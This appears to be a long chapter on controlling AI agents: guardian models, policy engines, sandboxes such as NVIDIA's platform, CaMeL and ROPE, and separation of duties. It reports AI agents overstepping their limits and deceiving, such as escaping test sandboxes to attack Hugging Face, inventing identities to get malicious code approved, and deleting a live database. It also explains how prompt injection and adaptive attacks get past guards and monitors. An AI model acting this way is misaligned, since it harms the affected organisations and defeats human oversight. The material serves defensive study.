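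Choosing a guard therefore involves a trade-off between capability and diversity. The guard needs to be good enough to follow the agent's work, but as models get better, their mistakes become more alike. A sensible compromise is to give a simple model a narrow question. It can notice a card number in a message without understanding the whole checkout page. Checking whether a change does what the programmer asked requires a capable model, and the shop has to accept that this model will share some of the agent's blind spots.

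The fixed rules did best in Yang's test because they work so differently from a language model, and they are also cheap. But they missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked in cloud computing and other areas they were not written for. Yang then added a set of rules for cloud systems. This cut the rules' overall miss rate by a fifth, but in every group of three models, at least one model already stopped each of the additional actions the rules caught. The shop should therefore test candidates for a second guard on the actions its existing guard missed, because the results are a much better guide to what a candidate will add than its own miss rate.

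### Where a different model helps and where it does not

A different model is most useful against failures that belong to one model or one supplier. Hugging Face could continue its investigation with a Chinese model after leading commercial models refused to read the attack data. A second model may also handle a programming language or an obscure command better than the first. If an attacker finds text that works only on one company's model, a guardian from another company has a fair chance of detecting it.

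All current language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, and AI Now's experiment showed that a single attack can work on models from two suppliers. A more resistant model can therefore lower the miss rate considerably, but its mistakes can still be correlated with the other model's, and an attacker can exploit that correlation.

Knight and Leveson's experiment used random tests, but an attacker can search for cases that both guards miss, and needs to find only one. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards for an older chatbot against attackers who knew the defences. They could not distinguish any pair's failures from those of two attacks on the same unprotected model. This may not hold for newer systems or for agents, but it is a reason to be wary of a low joint miss rate measured without an attacker. Against hostile text in particular, the shop gains most from a second check that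 does not have to interpret the text.

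## Controls enforced outside the model

A control outside the model is a limit that ordinary software or hardware enforces regardless of the model's output. Suppose the online shop lets its bug-fixing agent send data only to the code store and the test server. An ordinary program can check every outgoing request against that list and block requests to any other destination. The program does not interpret text, so an attacker cannot persuade it to make an exception. It will block a request to an attacker's website whether someone hijacked the agent, the agent made a mistake or it had a good reason to go there.

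### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, studies for the US Air Force examined how one computer could serve many people without exposing their secrets to one another. They produced the idea of a reference monitor, a single checkpoint between everything that can act on a computer, such as people and programs, and everything that needs protection, such as files. Every request must pass through it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. US government guidance, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, still describes the idea but leaves it out of every standard set of controls, including the set for high-impact systems.

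A guardian agent can meet the first requirement because the harness decides which actions are sent to the agent for review. Claude Code doesn't send its reviewer edits made inside the project, but Anthropic could change that without changing the model.

The second requirement is harder to meet. An attacker doesn't need to alter the guardian's software if a sentence in a file can change the guardian's verdict. Developers can limit what the guardian reads, but it must at least read the proposed action, and a hijacked agent may have written that action.

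The third is not currently possible, because nobody can work out from a model's billions of internal numbers how it will respond to every text, and no test can cover every text.

A policy engine is an ordinary program that compares requests with written rules. It can meet all three requirements if its builders put it on the only route out of the agent's environment, run it where the agent cannot change it, and keep it simple. The same request then always gets the same answer, however the agent justifies it.

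*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains when a defence can be swayed by wording. It tested ten defences on five models, first with fixed hostile texts and then with texts that another AI revised over six rounds. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for hostile text, stopped all the fixed attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the revised ones succeeded. Against DRIFT, which limits the agent's actions but also uses a model to judge what it reads, the attacks' success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. Two other defences track where data came from, so rewording alone cannot defeat them if their rules are correct. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones resist more of these attacks, but the results show why a low miss rate on fixed attacks is weak evidence that a guard that reads text is effective.

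### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

NVIDIA announced a platform built on this principle on 28 September 2026. NVIDIA (2026) compares it to a web browser. The web became safer when browsers began treating the code in web pages as untrusted and isolating each page from the rest of the computer, and NVIDIA wants agents to face similar independent controls. The comparison is a good argument for isolation, but it also suggests a limit, because a visitor may still type a password into a fraudulent page that the browser has isolated perfectly.

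The platform's two main parts are OpenShell, open-source software that runs the agent and limits its access, and Sentry, an optional watchdog on separate hardware. If the shop ran its bug-fixing agent on the full platform, a job would go roughly as follows, according to Infosecurity Magazine and Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*.

1. OpenShell starts the agent in a sandbox. The kernel, the core of the operating system, limits which files the agent can open and what its programs can do.
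2. When the agent tries to reach something outside, such as the code store, the request goes to a supervisor paired with that sandbox.
3. The supervisor compares the request with the shop's policy. If the agent needs more access, a person can approve or reject the extra permission. Salesforce, for example, has connected this step to its Slack messaging service.
4. OpenShell also manages credentials. The usual aim of such a system is to let an agent use a service without ever holding the password or key, so that a hijacked agent has no secret to give away.
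5. Meanwhile, Sentry monitors the agent from a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. If the agent tries to cross its software boundary, Sentry can quarantine or stop it.

Sentry's position matters because an agent that breaks out of its sandbox might take over the server and switch off any monitor running there, but it would still not control the BlueField-4. In one of NVIDIA's system designs, the BlueField-4 sits on the path between the agent and its model. The agent needs the model for every step, so cutting that connection would stop the agent even if it controlled the rest of the server.

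The design therefore addresses the first two requirements of a reference monitor quite well. It addresses the third less well because the sandbox depends on an operating system kernel, and a modern kernel contains too much code to test completely.

These parts exist, and anyone can inspect OpenShell's code, but how well they work is less clear. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent in milliseconds, though neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Help Net Security cites an outside test of this. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures only how fast Sentry responds after it recognises a violation, not how many violations it misses or how often it stops an agent that has done nothing wrong. Speed was also not the main problem in the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI's staff had seen a warning sign weeks earlier.

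NVIDIA presents the platform as a response to agents that broke out of test environments, as OpenAI's did before that attack. Whether it would have stopped OpenAI's agents depends on the policy. They got out through an internal software package service that they were allowed to use, so a supervisor that checked only the destination of each request would have approved their first steps. A stricter policy that allowed them only to download named packages might have blocked those steps. Once the agents controlled the service, their traffic reached the internet from there, so a supervisor attached to their own sandboxes could have missed it. Sentry might have caught what the supervisor missed, but only if it classified the agents' behaviour as a violation. The platform could plausibly have prevented the breach, but nobody has shown that it would have.

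NVIDIA says more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are working with the platform. This shows interest but isn't evidence that the controls work. Sentry requires supported hardware, which NVIDIA sells, so a small shop that rents its agents would depend on its supplier to install it.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

A list of permitted addresses doesn't stop an attacker whose target is on the list, such as one who wants to make a malicious change to the code repository. CaMeL, a design from 2025, tries to prevent untrusted content from determining the agent's actions by dividing the work between two models, one that plans the actions and one that reads the untrusted content.

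Suppose the programmer asks the agent to send Maria a summary of today's bug reports. The planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but none of the reports. It writes a short program that fetches the reports, has them summarised and emails the summary to Maria. An interpreter, ordinary software that carries out a program step by step, then runs it. When the program needs the summary, the interpreter passes the reports to the reading model, which has no tools. The interpreter also tracks where each piece of data came from and can check that origin against a policy before each tool call. A policy might, for example, forbid sending anything from the customer database to an outside address.

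Suppose one report contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. The instruction may fool the reading model, but the model can only produce a bad summary, because the program has no step that fetches the customer list and nothing in a report can add one.

Untrusted content still has some influence. If the program wakes an engineer whenever a report looks urgent, an attacker can wake the engineer by writing a report that looks urgent. Maria might also act on a misleading summary. Like a sandbox, CaMeL could stop a hostile file from making a guardian agent run a command, but not from convincing it that the file is safe.

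In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the design on teams of agents in which a coordinator assigns jobs to specialists. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it. The improvement was largest for older models, such as GPT-4.1, where the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test could not show whether CaMeL would make it safer. A more determined attacker would probably have succeeded sometimes, since every model in the large public competition eventually failed.

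On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL's protection reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *AutoDojo* found a similar trade-off. CaMeL was the most effective of its ten defences overall, but it also reduced ordinary performance the most on four of the five models.

Most of the failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. This works particularly badly for fixing bugs, since a programmer usually has to read one failed test before deciding what to try next. The fixed plan also let some ordinary mistakes through. When a specialist agent could not find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for different dates, and later steps used that data without detecting the mismatch. Stronger models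 coped better with these constraints, so the loss in performance may continue to shrink. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, helped design the original CaMeL, but he and his colleagues report these failures openly.

### Passing untrusted text between agents

The 0.2% of attacks that still succeeded all worked because CaMeL trusts the user's request, even though it treats what a tool returns as untrusted. When one agent gives another a job, the first agent becomes the second agent's user, so any hostile text in its message arrives as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, and the last agent in the chain emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

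The hostile line in the shop's log worked the same way, so CaMeL would not have protected the shop if applied to each agent separately.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the gap exists even when the system is set up carefully. They assume that a user can ask any agent to run one of its tools and pass the result to another agent. Under that assumption, in any team of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted text, at least one possible request lets that text shape another agent's plan.

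Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides every message between agents into an instruction and a sealed package of data. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction but never opens the package. The interpreter enforces the division by refusing any message whose instruction depends on what a tool returned. None of the attacks succeeded against this version, and it completed only about 3 percentage points fewer of the maintenance tasks than ordinary CaMeL. (With 949 attempts per model, a true success rate of up to about 0.4% would still be consistent with seeing none.)

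In the shop, the repair agent would have to plan its repairs without reading the fault report. This is close to giving it a fixed list of repairs. It offers the same protection against the hostile line and has the same drawback when a fault is unexpected.

Multi-CaMeL works only where agents communicate through formal requests arranged in a hierarchy. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared storage and conversations between agents of equal rank for future work. This gap is important because OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through messages on a shared service.

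### Checking where a value came from

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read anything and change its plan as it works, instead of holding it to a fixed plan. It checks only the actions that change something, and only the details of those actions that an attacker would most want to control, such as who receives a payment.

Suppose an employee asks the shop's customer service agent to refund order 5512. Before the agent starts, a model given only trusted information, including the employee's request, decides which sources may supply each important detail. In this case, the account number must come from the shop's order records. As the agent works, an ordinary program labels everything it reads by source, using facts that the platform can verify, such as which account sent an email, and ignoring any statements in the text about where it came from. When the agent tries to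 issue the refund, another ordinary program checks that the account number appears in a permitted source. If the number appears only in a customer's message, the program blocks the refund, however convincing the message is.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on 60 tasks in which the agent often had to change its plan as it learned more. With GPT-4o-mini, an unprotected agent completed 28 tasks, and 49.6% of attacks on it succeeded. With ROPE, the agent completed 22 tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. The agent completed 11 tasks with DRIFT, the next best of the strong defences, and none with CaMeL.

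CaMeL scored zero here but had only moderate losses in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, probably because the tasks here were harder to plan in advance and the models were weaker. ROPE's designers also chose the comparison, and some of them worked on *AutoDojo*, so an outside team needs to repeat it. For now, the safest conclusion is that the performance loss from such a design depends heavily on the job. For example, a fixed plan suits sending a weekly summary but not investigating an unfamiliar fault.

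ROPE has gaps of its own. It can confirm that an account number belongs to a real order, but a hostile message might still cause the agent to refund the wrong order. It does not restrict details that the user leaves open, such as the wording of an email. It can also block a correct value that the agent calculated, such as half the price of an order, because that number appears in no permitted source.

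### Four agent systems under attack

These designs are mostly research prototypes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, May 2026) examines four general-purpose assistants that people already use. They run on a user's own machine and connect to files, messages and outside services. OpenClaw is the popular original. IronClaw is a version that puts security first, Nanobot has a deliberately small code base, and NemoClaw is an NVIDIA product that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

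They treated the language model as completely untrusted, much as an operating system must protect itself from a user who clicks on anything. They then tried 16 attacks, each from either another user of the assistant or a malicious add-on. The table counts the attacks that worked on each system and leaves out those that did not apply to it.

| System | Attacks on files, settings and secrets that a sandbox should protect | Other attacks |
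|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5 of 5 worked | 11 of 11 worked |
| IronClaw | 1 of 5 | 6 of 7 |
| Nanobot | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| NemoClaw | 1 of 5 | 10 of 11 |

OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default, and all five attacks in the first column worked against it. Only two of the 15 attempts against the other three systems succeeded. For example, the researchers could not get NemoClaw to reveal its stored credentials. This is good evidence that sandboxes work well for their intended purpose.

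The last column shows that they do little outside it. NemoClaw puts a boundary around the whole assistant but does not separate the assistant's users or add-ons from one another. In all four systems, one user could read another's conversations, and the assistant could message people it was not supposed to contact. NemoClaw's result is also a reason for caution about NVIDIA's newer platform. A strong boundary around the shop's agent would not stop one customer from seeing another's order if the agent served both from the same memory.

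These counts do not measure how often attacks would succeed in practice. An attack counted as a success if it worked once in three attempts, and the systems mostly ran with their recommended default settings. Pirch and colleagues also excluded coding agents such as Claude Code, which usually run under tighter control. But when they repeated the tests on IronClaw with two other models, including GPT-5.5, most of the attacks still worked. The weaknesses were therefore mainly in the surrounding software, so developers can fix many of them without waiting for a better model.

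### Harmful actions inside a working sandbox

An agent can also do harm without breaking any technical limit. Britain's AI Security Institute conducted 122 test runs, and in ten of them agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. One agent invented identities to get malicious code approved. None of the actions involved escaping the sandbox.

The institute's conditions were permissive, so the one-in-12 figure should not be read as an estimate for ordinary use. Still, a better sandbox would not have prevented any of the 19 actions, though a tighter policy could have prevented some. For example, the agents would have found it much harder to use their invented identities if they had been able to read websites but not create accounts or post messages. But many useful jobs require an agent to post something, and a rule that allows posting usually allows deceptive messages as well as honest ones.

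*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a similar example from office work. If an agent that is allowed to send email is hijacked, it can hide sensitive data in an ordinary-looking message. A policy engine can restrict who receives the message and which files the agent may use. Deciding whether a particular sentence gives away too much takes judgement, which a guardian agent can add to the fixed rules.

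### Writing the policy and trusting the software

Someone has to write the rules that a policy engine enforces. ROPE's guarantee, for instance, holds only if its list includes every tool that can change something and every detail that could cause harm, because a tool missing from the list gets no check. Ma and colleagues had an AI model draft the list from descriptions of the tools and then reviewed it themselves. This is safer than asking a model to judge each action, because the draft is finished before any hostile text arrives.

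The work also grows with the number of agents. If the shop's 50 agents each had ten tools, with two sensitive details per tool, somebody would have to write 1,000 rules and revise them whenever a tool changed. Agents that do similar jobs could share rules, but a shared rule is often too permissive for some of them. Pirch and colleagues found that running these assistants securely takes detailed knowledge of the system, which most users lack, and they argue that the default settings should therefore be safe. It also matters who may change the rules, since in two of the four systems an attacker could alter the assistant's configuration.

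Finally, enforcement software has faults like any other software. OpenClaw accumulated more than 100 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in its first six months, five of them critical. In some programs, CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of untrusted data and label a value as trusted when hostile content helped determine it. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so its guarantee holds in theory but not always in the current code. *Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes part of the difficulty to Python, the language in which CaMeL writes its plans, and recommends a simpler language that is easier to analyse. That would bring the interpreter closer to the third requirement of a reference monitor.

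A small program is easier to check, but it still lacks any protections its developers didn't think to add. Nanobot's core has fewer than 6,000 lines of code, and seven of the 15 attacks that applied to it still worked.

Developers can fix faults of this kind, unlike prompt injection, which they cannot yet fix. But capable agents are now good at finding such faults, so a company has to install fixes quickly.

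The shop can still use a guardian agent alongside these controls, but it should limit the guardian's authority. The policy engine could let the guardian block an action or suspend an agent, but not grant access that the written policy denies. An attacker who fooled the guardian could then get a harmful action through only if the policy already allowed it. The attacker could also trick the guardian into stopping useful work, so the shop would need a quick way to restart an agent that the guardian suspended by mistake.

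## Dividing duties among agents, people and companies

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single person or program can complete it alone. A guardian that can block an action but cannot grant access is an example, because it holds only part of the power over that action. Accountants used this rule long before computers. A clerk who orders goods, records their arrival and pays for them can invent a supplier and pay himself. If three people do those jobs, a dishonest clerk has to recruit or deceive the other two.

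### From the accounts office to the computer

Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They credited R. Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because the owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. Banks do this with safe-deposit boxes, and some nuclear weapons fire only if two people both give the correct command.

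Prompt injection is a kind of deception. Requiring two parties to approve an action therefore helps against it only if the attacker has to deceive each of them separately, and not if the same malicious text can fool both.

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that commercial security is mainly about preventing fraud and error, and that methods designed to protect military secrets do not achieve this. A computer usually cannot check whether its records are true, for example whether a recorded delivery ever reached the warehouse. Nash and Poland's *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990) explains that Clark and Wilson's answer was to split each operation into parts and have a different person carry out each one. Someone who has seen the goods can then catch a false entry. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity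 Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a three-day meeting held in October 1987 to respond to Clark and Wilson's paper.

The rule is now part of standard government guidance. Control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the American standards agency NIST, requires an organisation to write down which duties it must separate and set access permissions to match. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists AC-5 for systems of moderate and high impact, so it has more official weight than the reference monitor, which is in none of the standard sets of controls. The explanatory text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* adds that staff who control access should not also run the audit. Otherwise they could grant themselves a power, use it and hide the evidence.

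### Fixed conflicts and conflicts within one transaction

A company can separate duties by job. Nash and Poland use the example of processing an invoice. Under a fixed rule, only clerks enter invoices into the system, only purchasing officers check them against the goods and the agreed price, and only supervisors approve payment.

Real offices rarely work this way. When invoices pile up, a purchasing officer with free time will help enter them, and a supervisor may check a complicated one. This is harmless as long as nobody performs two steps on the same invoice. Nash and Poland therefore propose a rule that the computer applies to each transaction. A user may carry out a step if she has permission for that type of step and has done no other step on that item.

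To enforce this, each invoice has a label with a slot for every step. A slot starts as "not yet executed" or "not permitted", and the computer writes in the user's name when the step is complete. Before the next step, the computer checks that the next user's name is not already in another slot. If someone changes the price on the invoice, the computer can clear the slots for the earlier checks, so staff have to repeat them.

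The label has to record individuals. Nash and Poland criticise earlier designs that checked only job titles, which let an officer with permission to enter and check invoices check an invoice they had entered themselves. Agents create the same problem on a larger scale. If the online shop runs 20 copies of one agent, all with the title "reviewer", the computer needs a separate identity for each copy to detect when one is reviewing its own work.

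Fixed roles are often the better choice for agents. The main drawback of fixed roles is idle staff, but the shop can start a new copy of a judging agent within seconds and stop paying for it when the work is done. The per-transaction rule is more useful where people and agents share the work. For example, a programmer who drafted a change should not authorise it, even if she may authorise everyone else's.

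Neither rule handles a conflict that Nash and Poland take from a paper by Jueneman, in which the data is about the user. An agent asked to judge a new limit on its own access has this conflict, even if it has performed no other step. The link between user and data is often indirect, so a standard product will struggle to detect the conflict. The shop can at least list the settings that govern its agents and keep those agents out of any decision about those settings.

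### Six roles in one repair

Suppose the shop keeps its product photos and its customers' invoices in one cloud storage area, and someone has accidentally made the whole area public. The photos have to stay public because the website displays them. The correct repair therefore closes the invoice folder and nothing else. It involves six roles:

1. **Proposing.** An agent notices the setting and drafts a change. It includes the old setting, so that the shop can reverse the repair.
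2. **Judging.** A guardian reads the current setting for itself and decides whether the draft would fix the fault without breaking the website.
3. **Authorising.** Someone responsible for the storage approves this exact change, once. A policy engine could do this for routine repairs, and a person for risky ones.
4. **Executing.** An ordinary program holds the only credential that can change storage settings. It confirms that the verdict and the approval both refer to the same change, then makes it.
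5. **Logging.** A separate service records each step. It accepts new entries but no edits.
6. **Changing policy.** Administrators decide who holds the other roles and what each may do. They should do this rarely, and never as part of a repair.

Many companies give several of these roles to one agent. At PocketOS, a coding agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's live database. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that, according to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. The agent could therefore propose, authorise and execute the deletion alone.

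The table shows what an attacker gains from each role in the shop.

| Role the attacker takes over | If one agent holds all six roles | If six separate holders have them |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | A hostile change takes effect at once | Can suggest a hostile change, which others may refuse |
| Judging | Can approve the attacker's own change | Can pass a bad proposal or reject a good one, but cannot make a change |
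| Authorising | Can give the attacker's own change official permission | Can approve a bad change, but only one that someone proposed and the guardian passed |
| Executing | Can change any setting the agent's credential reaches | Can still change any storage setting, but cannot erase the record |
| Logging | Can hide everything above | Can hide or forge records, but cannot change the storage |
| Changing policy | Can remove any rule that gets in the way | Can assign the other roles to the attacker, unless a second person must agree |

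When one agent holds every role, every row has the same outcome, because an attacker who takes over one role has taken over the rest. Splitting the roles helps a great deal in most rows, but much less for executing and changing policy.

The executing program holds the credential, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need a proposal or an approval. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of deceiving each of the proposing agent, the guardian and whoever authorises the change, and a one in 100 chance of taking over the executing program. If the deceptions are independent, all three succeed once in 1,000 attempts on average. Taking over the executing program is then ten times as likely to succeed as deceiving all three, and a second guardian would barely reduce the total risk. The shop would do better to keep that program small, give it no language model and limit its credential to a few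 settings.

Changing policy is dangerous because someone who lacks a permission may be able to grant it to himself. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could read a file, one must check whether he has permission now, whether he could change the permissions, whether he could change who may change them, and so on. The shop can stop this regress by requiring two people to agree to any policy change and giving agents no part in it.

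Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of using records as a substitute for prevention, because a clever attacker can erase the records of a break-in. The logging service therefore needs to run somewhere the executing program cannot alter.

### When six names hide one holder

The shop could give the six roles to six agents and still have almost no separation. If two roles share something that an attacker can take over or corrupt, they may function as one role. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is to minimise mechanisms that several users share and all depend on, because each could carry information or damage between them.

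Measurements of joint mistakes indicate that roles running on one model share its weaknesses. Sharing an account is worse, because the computer cannot distinguish between its users. If the proposing agent works under a programmer's account, it can approve its own proposals in her name, and the log will record that a person approved them. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture quoted by MeriTalk (2026), said he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles. He advises giving agents minimal access of their own.

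Shared memory lets one error reach every role that reads it. Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records a wrong account number, which other agents then use without checking. In the shop, if an attacker planted a note that the invoices are meant to be public, the proposing agent could find no fault and the guardian could reject a repair as a mistake. The guardian therefore needs a memory that the proposing agent cannot write to.

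A shared administrator can defeat the division of duties even if everything else is separate. Anyone who can reset the credentials for all six roles can act as all six, and so can anyone who steals that person's password.

The RGL250, a hand-held device from the 1980s that financial institutions used to protect payment instructions, shows how much care separating duties takes. It generated an eight-digit code, which served as a signature, only after one officer from a Green team and one from a Yellow team had approved the payment. It recognised up to 12 officers, but each day a manager activated only one or two from each team, to make collusion harder. Several thousand were in use by 1990, and auditors widely accepted them. However, a manager could also be an authorising officer, and managers could change passwords. In principle, a manager on the Green team might have been able to reset a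 Yellow officer's password and supply both approvals.

According to AC-5, separation of duties reduces the risk of abuse "without collusion". It does much less against people who cooperate, and agents can end up cooperating without planning to, as when a hostile line in one agent's report passes into another's instructions. Rotating officers each day made it harder for two people to plan a fraud, but rotating copies of the same agent achieves much less, because text that fools one copy will probably fool the next.

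### How modest permissions add up

Roles can also be so separate that each holder assumes another has made the important decision. Kovrr describes three agents that handle payments. The first may draft a payment instruction, the second may check its format, and the third may submit any instruction that has passed the check. Each permission looks reasonable, but if the first agent drafts a correctly formatted payment to a stranger, the second will pass it and the third will submit it. Together the three agents can pay anyone, an authority that nobody granted to any of them.

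No one in this chain decides whether the shop owes the money. The second agent approves only the instruction's format, but the third treats that approval as permission to pay. Kovrr, which sells software that records such chains, describes no real theft of this kind. The mechanism is still credible, because Meged got secrets out of Anthropic's coding agent by combining two decisions that were each harmless on their own.

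Each permission is acceptable on its own, so reviewing the agents one at a time will not reveal the problem. Somebody has to review what chains of agents can do, and the shop's 50 agents could form 117,600 chains of three. Restricting which agents may pass work to one another would rule out most of these chains, so that is the place to start. Kovrr suggests putting agents that propose actions in a separate tier from agents that approve or execute them, and allowing no delegation chain to cross between the tiers. It also warns that an agent that asks another for help may give the helper all of its own access unless the handover is limited.

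Nash and Poland's label offers a simple safeguard for the payment. If each instruction has a slot for the decision that the shop owes the money, an ordinary program can block the instruction until someone with the authority to make that decision has filled the slot. An agent that checks formats could not fill it, whatever its report contained.

This works only for transactions that the shop anticipated. Suppose one agent can read customers' addresses to print delivery labels, and another can publish text on the website. If the first passes the addresses to the second, the second can publish them, although nobody would think of this as a transaction with steps to approve. Tracking where data came from, as CaMeL and ROPE do, protects better here. So does following AC-5's advice to consider all of an organisation's systems together, since the two agents may belong to different departments.

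### Guardians from the agent's vendor or from another

The same reasoning applies to companies, such as a vendor that supplies the shop's working agent as well as its guardian, access controls and logs.

Customers have good reasons to accept a guardian from the agent's own vendor. The vendor knows its product best, can give the guardian access to information hidden from outsiders, such as the agent's reasoning, and can repair the faults the guardian finds. But the vendor also has a commercial reason not to publicize its agent's failures, and a break-in at the vendor could compromise both the agent and its guardian.

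*Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, who argues that AI companies can't be expected to police themselves in the way every customer wants, because customers differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Even an honest vendor will choose badly for some customers if it sets one balance between misses and false alarms for all of them. GuidePoint sells security services, but the point is sound.

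Buying the guardian from a second vendor removes the conflict of interest but gives a third company wide access to the shop's systems. It may also add little variety, since both vendors may have built their products on the same model. The shop should ask which model the guardian uses before it counts the second vendor as independent.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a broader case for independence in an essay on 10 October 2026, arguing that companies should treat powerful models as insider risks, much like employees with wide access. Financial Express' *Insider risks* quotes his explanation that any capable actor with such access can make mistakes or be compromised, whether or not it is malicious. His central proposal is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety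 controls* gives the example of a model that may recommend a transaction but not approve or execute it, the same split as in the shop's repair.

NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) sets out his seven principles, of which three concern independence most directly:

- The company, not the model, determines what the model can reach and do, and the model cannot give itself more access.
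- Every meaningful action leaves evidence that people can read and that is hard to tamper with, so that investigators need not rely on the model's own account.
- The process of testing a system is independent of the model under test, so that the model never controls both its behaviour and the evidence about it.

Nadella also wants a separate model or mechanism to help verify any high-impact action, but he does not think this is enough on its own. According to Clubic's *Pour le patron de Microsoft, l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite*, he finds it useful to have models test one another but warns that this may leave black boxes watching other black boxes. He therefore wants the controls to stay outside the model.

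Nadella's argument is persuasive but incomplete, because controls can be independent of a model and still come from the model's supplier. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* notes that Microsoft makes an AI assistant, Copilot, and supplies businesses with AI models and infrastructure. A company could buy its models, access controls and logging from Microsoft, follow most of Nadella's principles and still depend on one supplier for all three. Nadella tells companies not to rely solely on assurances from whoever makes their models, and that advice should apply to Microsoft too.

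Who holds the credentials, the log and the power to stop an agent matters more to the shop than who sells the guardian. A shop that holds all three can replace either vendor, but if the agent's vendor holds them, a guardian from another company can do little more than advise.

### Outside auditors and evaluators

A shop can't inspect how an AI developer trains or tests its models, so it has to rely on someone who can. In late September 2026, leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord to "self-police" AI development. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

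With an external auditor, the people who judge the work are separate from those who do it, at least in principle. How independent the auditor is in practice depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, which records the auditor may see and who decides what to publish. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was only partly independent, because OpenAI had some control over what it covered and published. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could end the arrangement. An audit law, such as the one in Illinois, is stronger in this respect because it also applies to companies that don't want an audit.

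Even an independent, well-paid auditor may see too little if the audit covers only one company. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI examined the Hugging Face attack in September. B Ravindran and Jayat Joshi, who work on AI safety in India, report in The New Indian Express that the panel found the evidence spread across several organisations, so no single company's logs could show everything that happened. An auditor who read only OpenAI's records would not know what the agents did inside Hugging Face.

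Outsiders also make mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, an outside company, had misconfigured the tests. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that one model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Ravindran and Joshi describe another case, from early October, in which researchers traced a group of agents on Tencent's cloud service that made more than 2,600 attempts to collect data from a Chinese mapping service. The agents sometimes used credentials found in public code, and they were reportedly part of an evaluation team's tests.

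An evaluator also holds dangerous powers. It runs capable agents, often with weakened safeguards, and may be the only party that has checked whether the test environment is sealed. The UN panel concluded that organisations must verify isolation rather than assume it, which suggests that this work should be divided too. One party can build the test environment, and another can try to reach the internet from inside it before any agent runs. The developer and the evaluator should agree in advance who does each task, or each may assume the other has checked.

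### What governments advise

The main official bodies address different people, and their advice overlaps less than the common themes suggest.

| Body | Who the advice is for | Main advice that bears on agents |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (United States) | Organisations that run information systems | Document which duties to separate, set access to match, and keep access control apart from audit |
| CISA and partners (United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand) | Organisations that adopt agents | Expect unexpected behaviour, start with low-risk uses and limit access |
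| NCSC (Britain) | Organisations that build or buy AI systems | As above, and put limits in ordinary software ahead of filters for hostile text |
| CERT-In (India) | AI developers, research labs and evaluators | Isolate tests, use fake targets and credentials, stop runs automatically and tell victims |

NIST gives the most direct advice on separating duties in its control AC-5, but it did not write the control with agents in mind. AC-5 calls for dividing functions among "different individuals or roles". An agent can hold a role, so the wording covers agents, but a company could satisfy it with six roles filled by agents that all run on one model under one administrator. In February 2026 a NIST centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents. This is a necessary step, because a company cannot separate agents that it can't tell apart. David Soto, the security chief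 at Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting".

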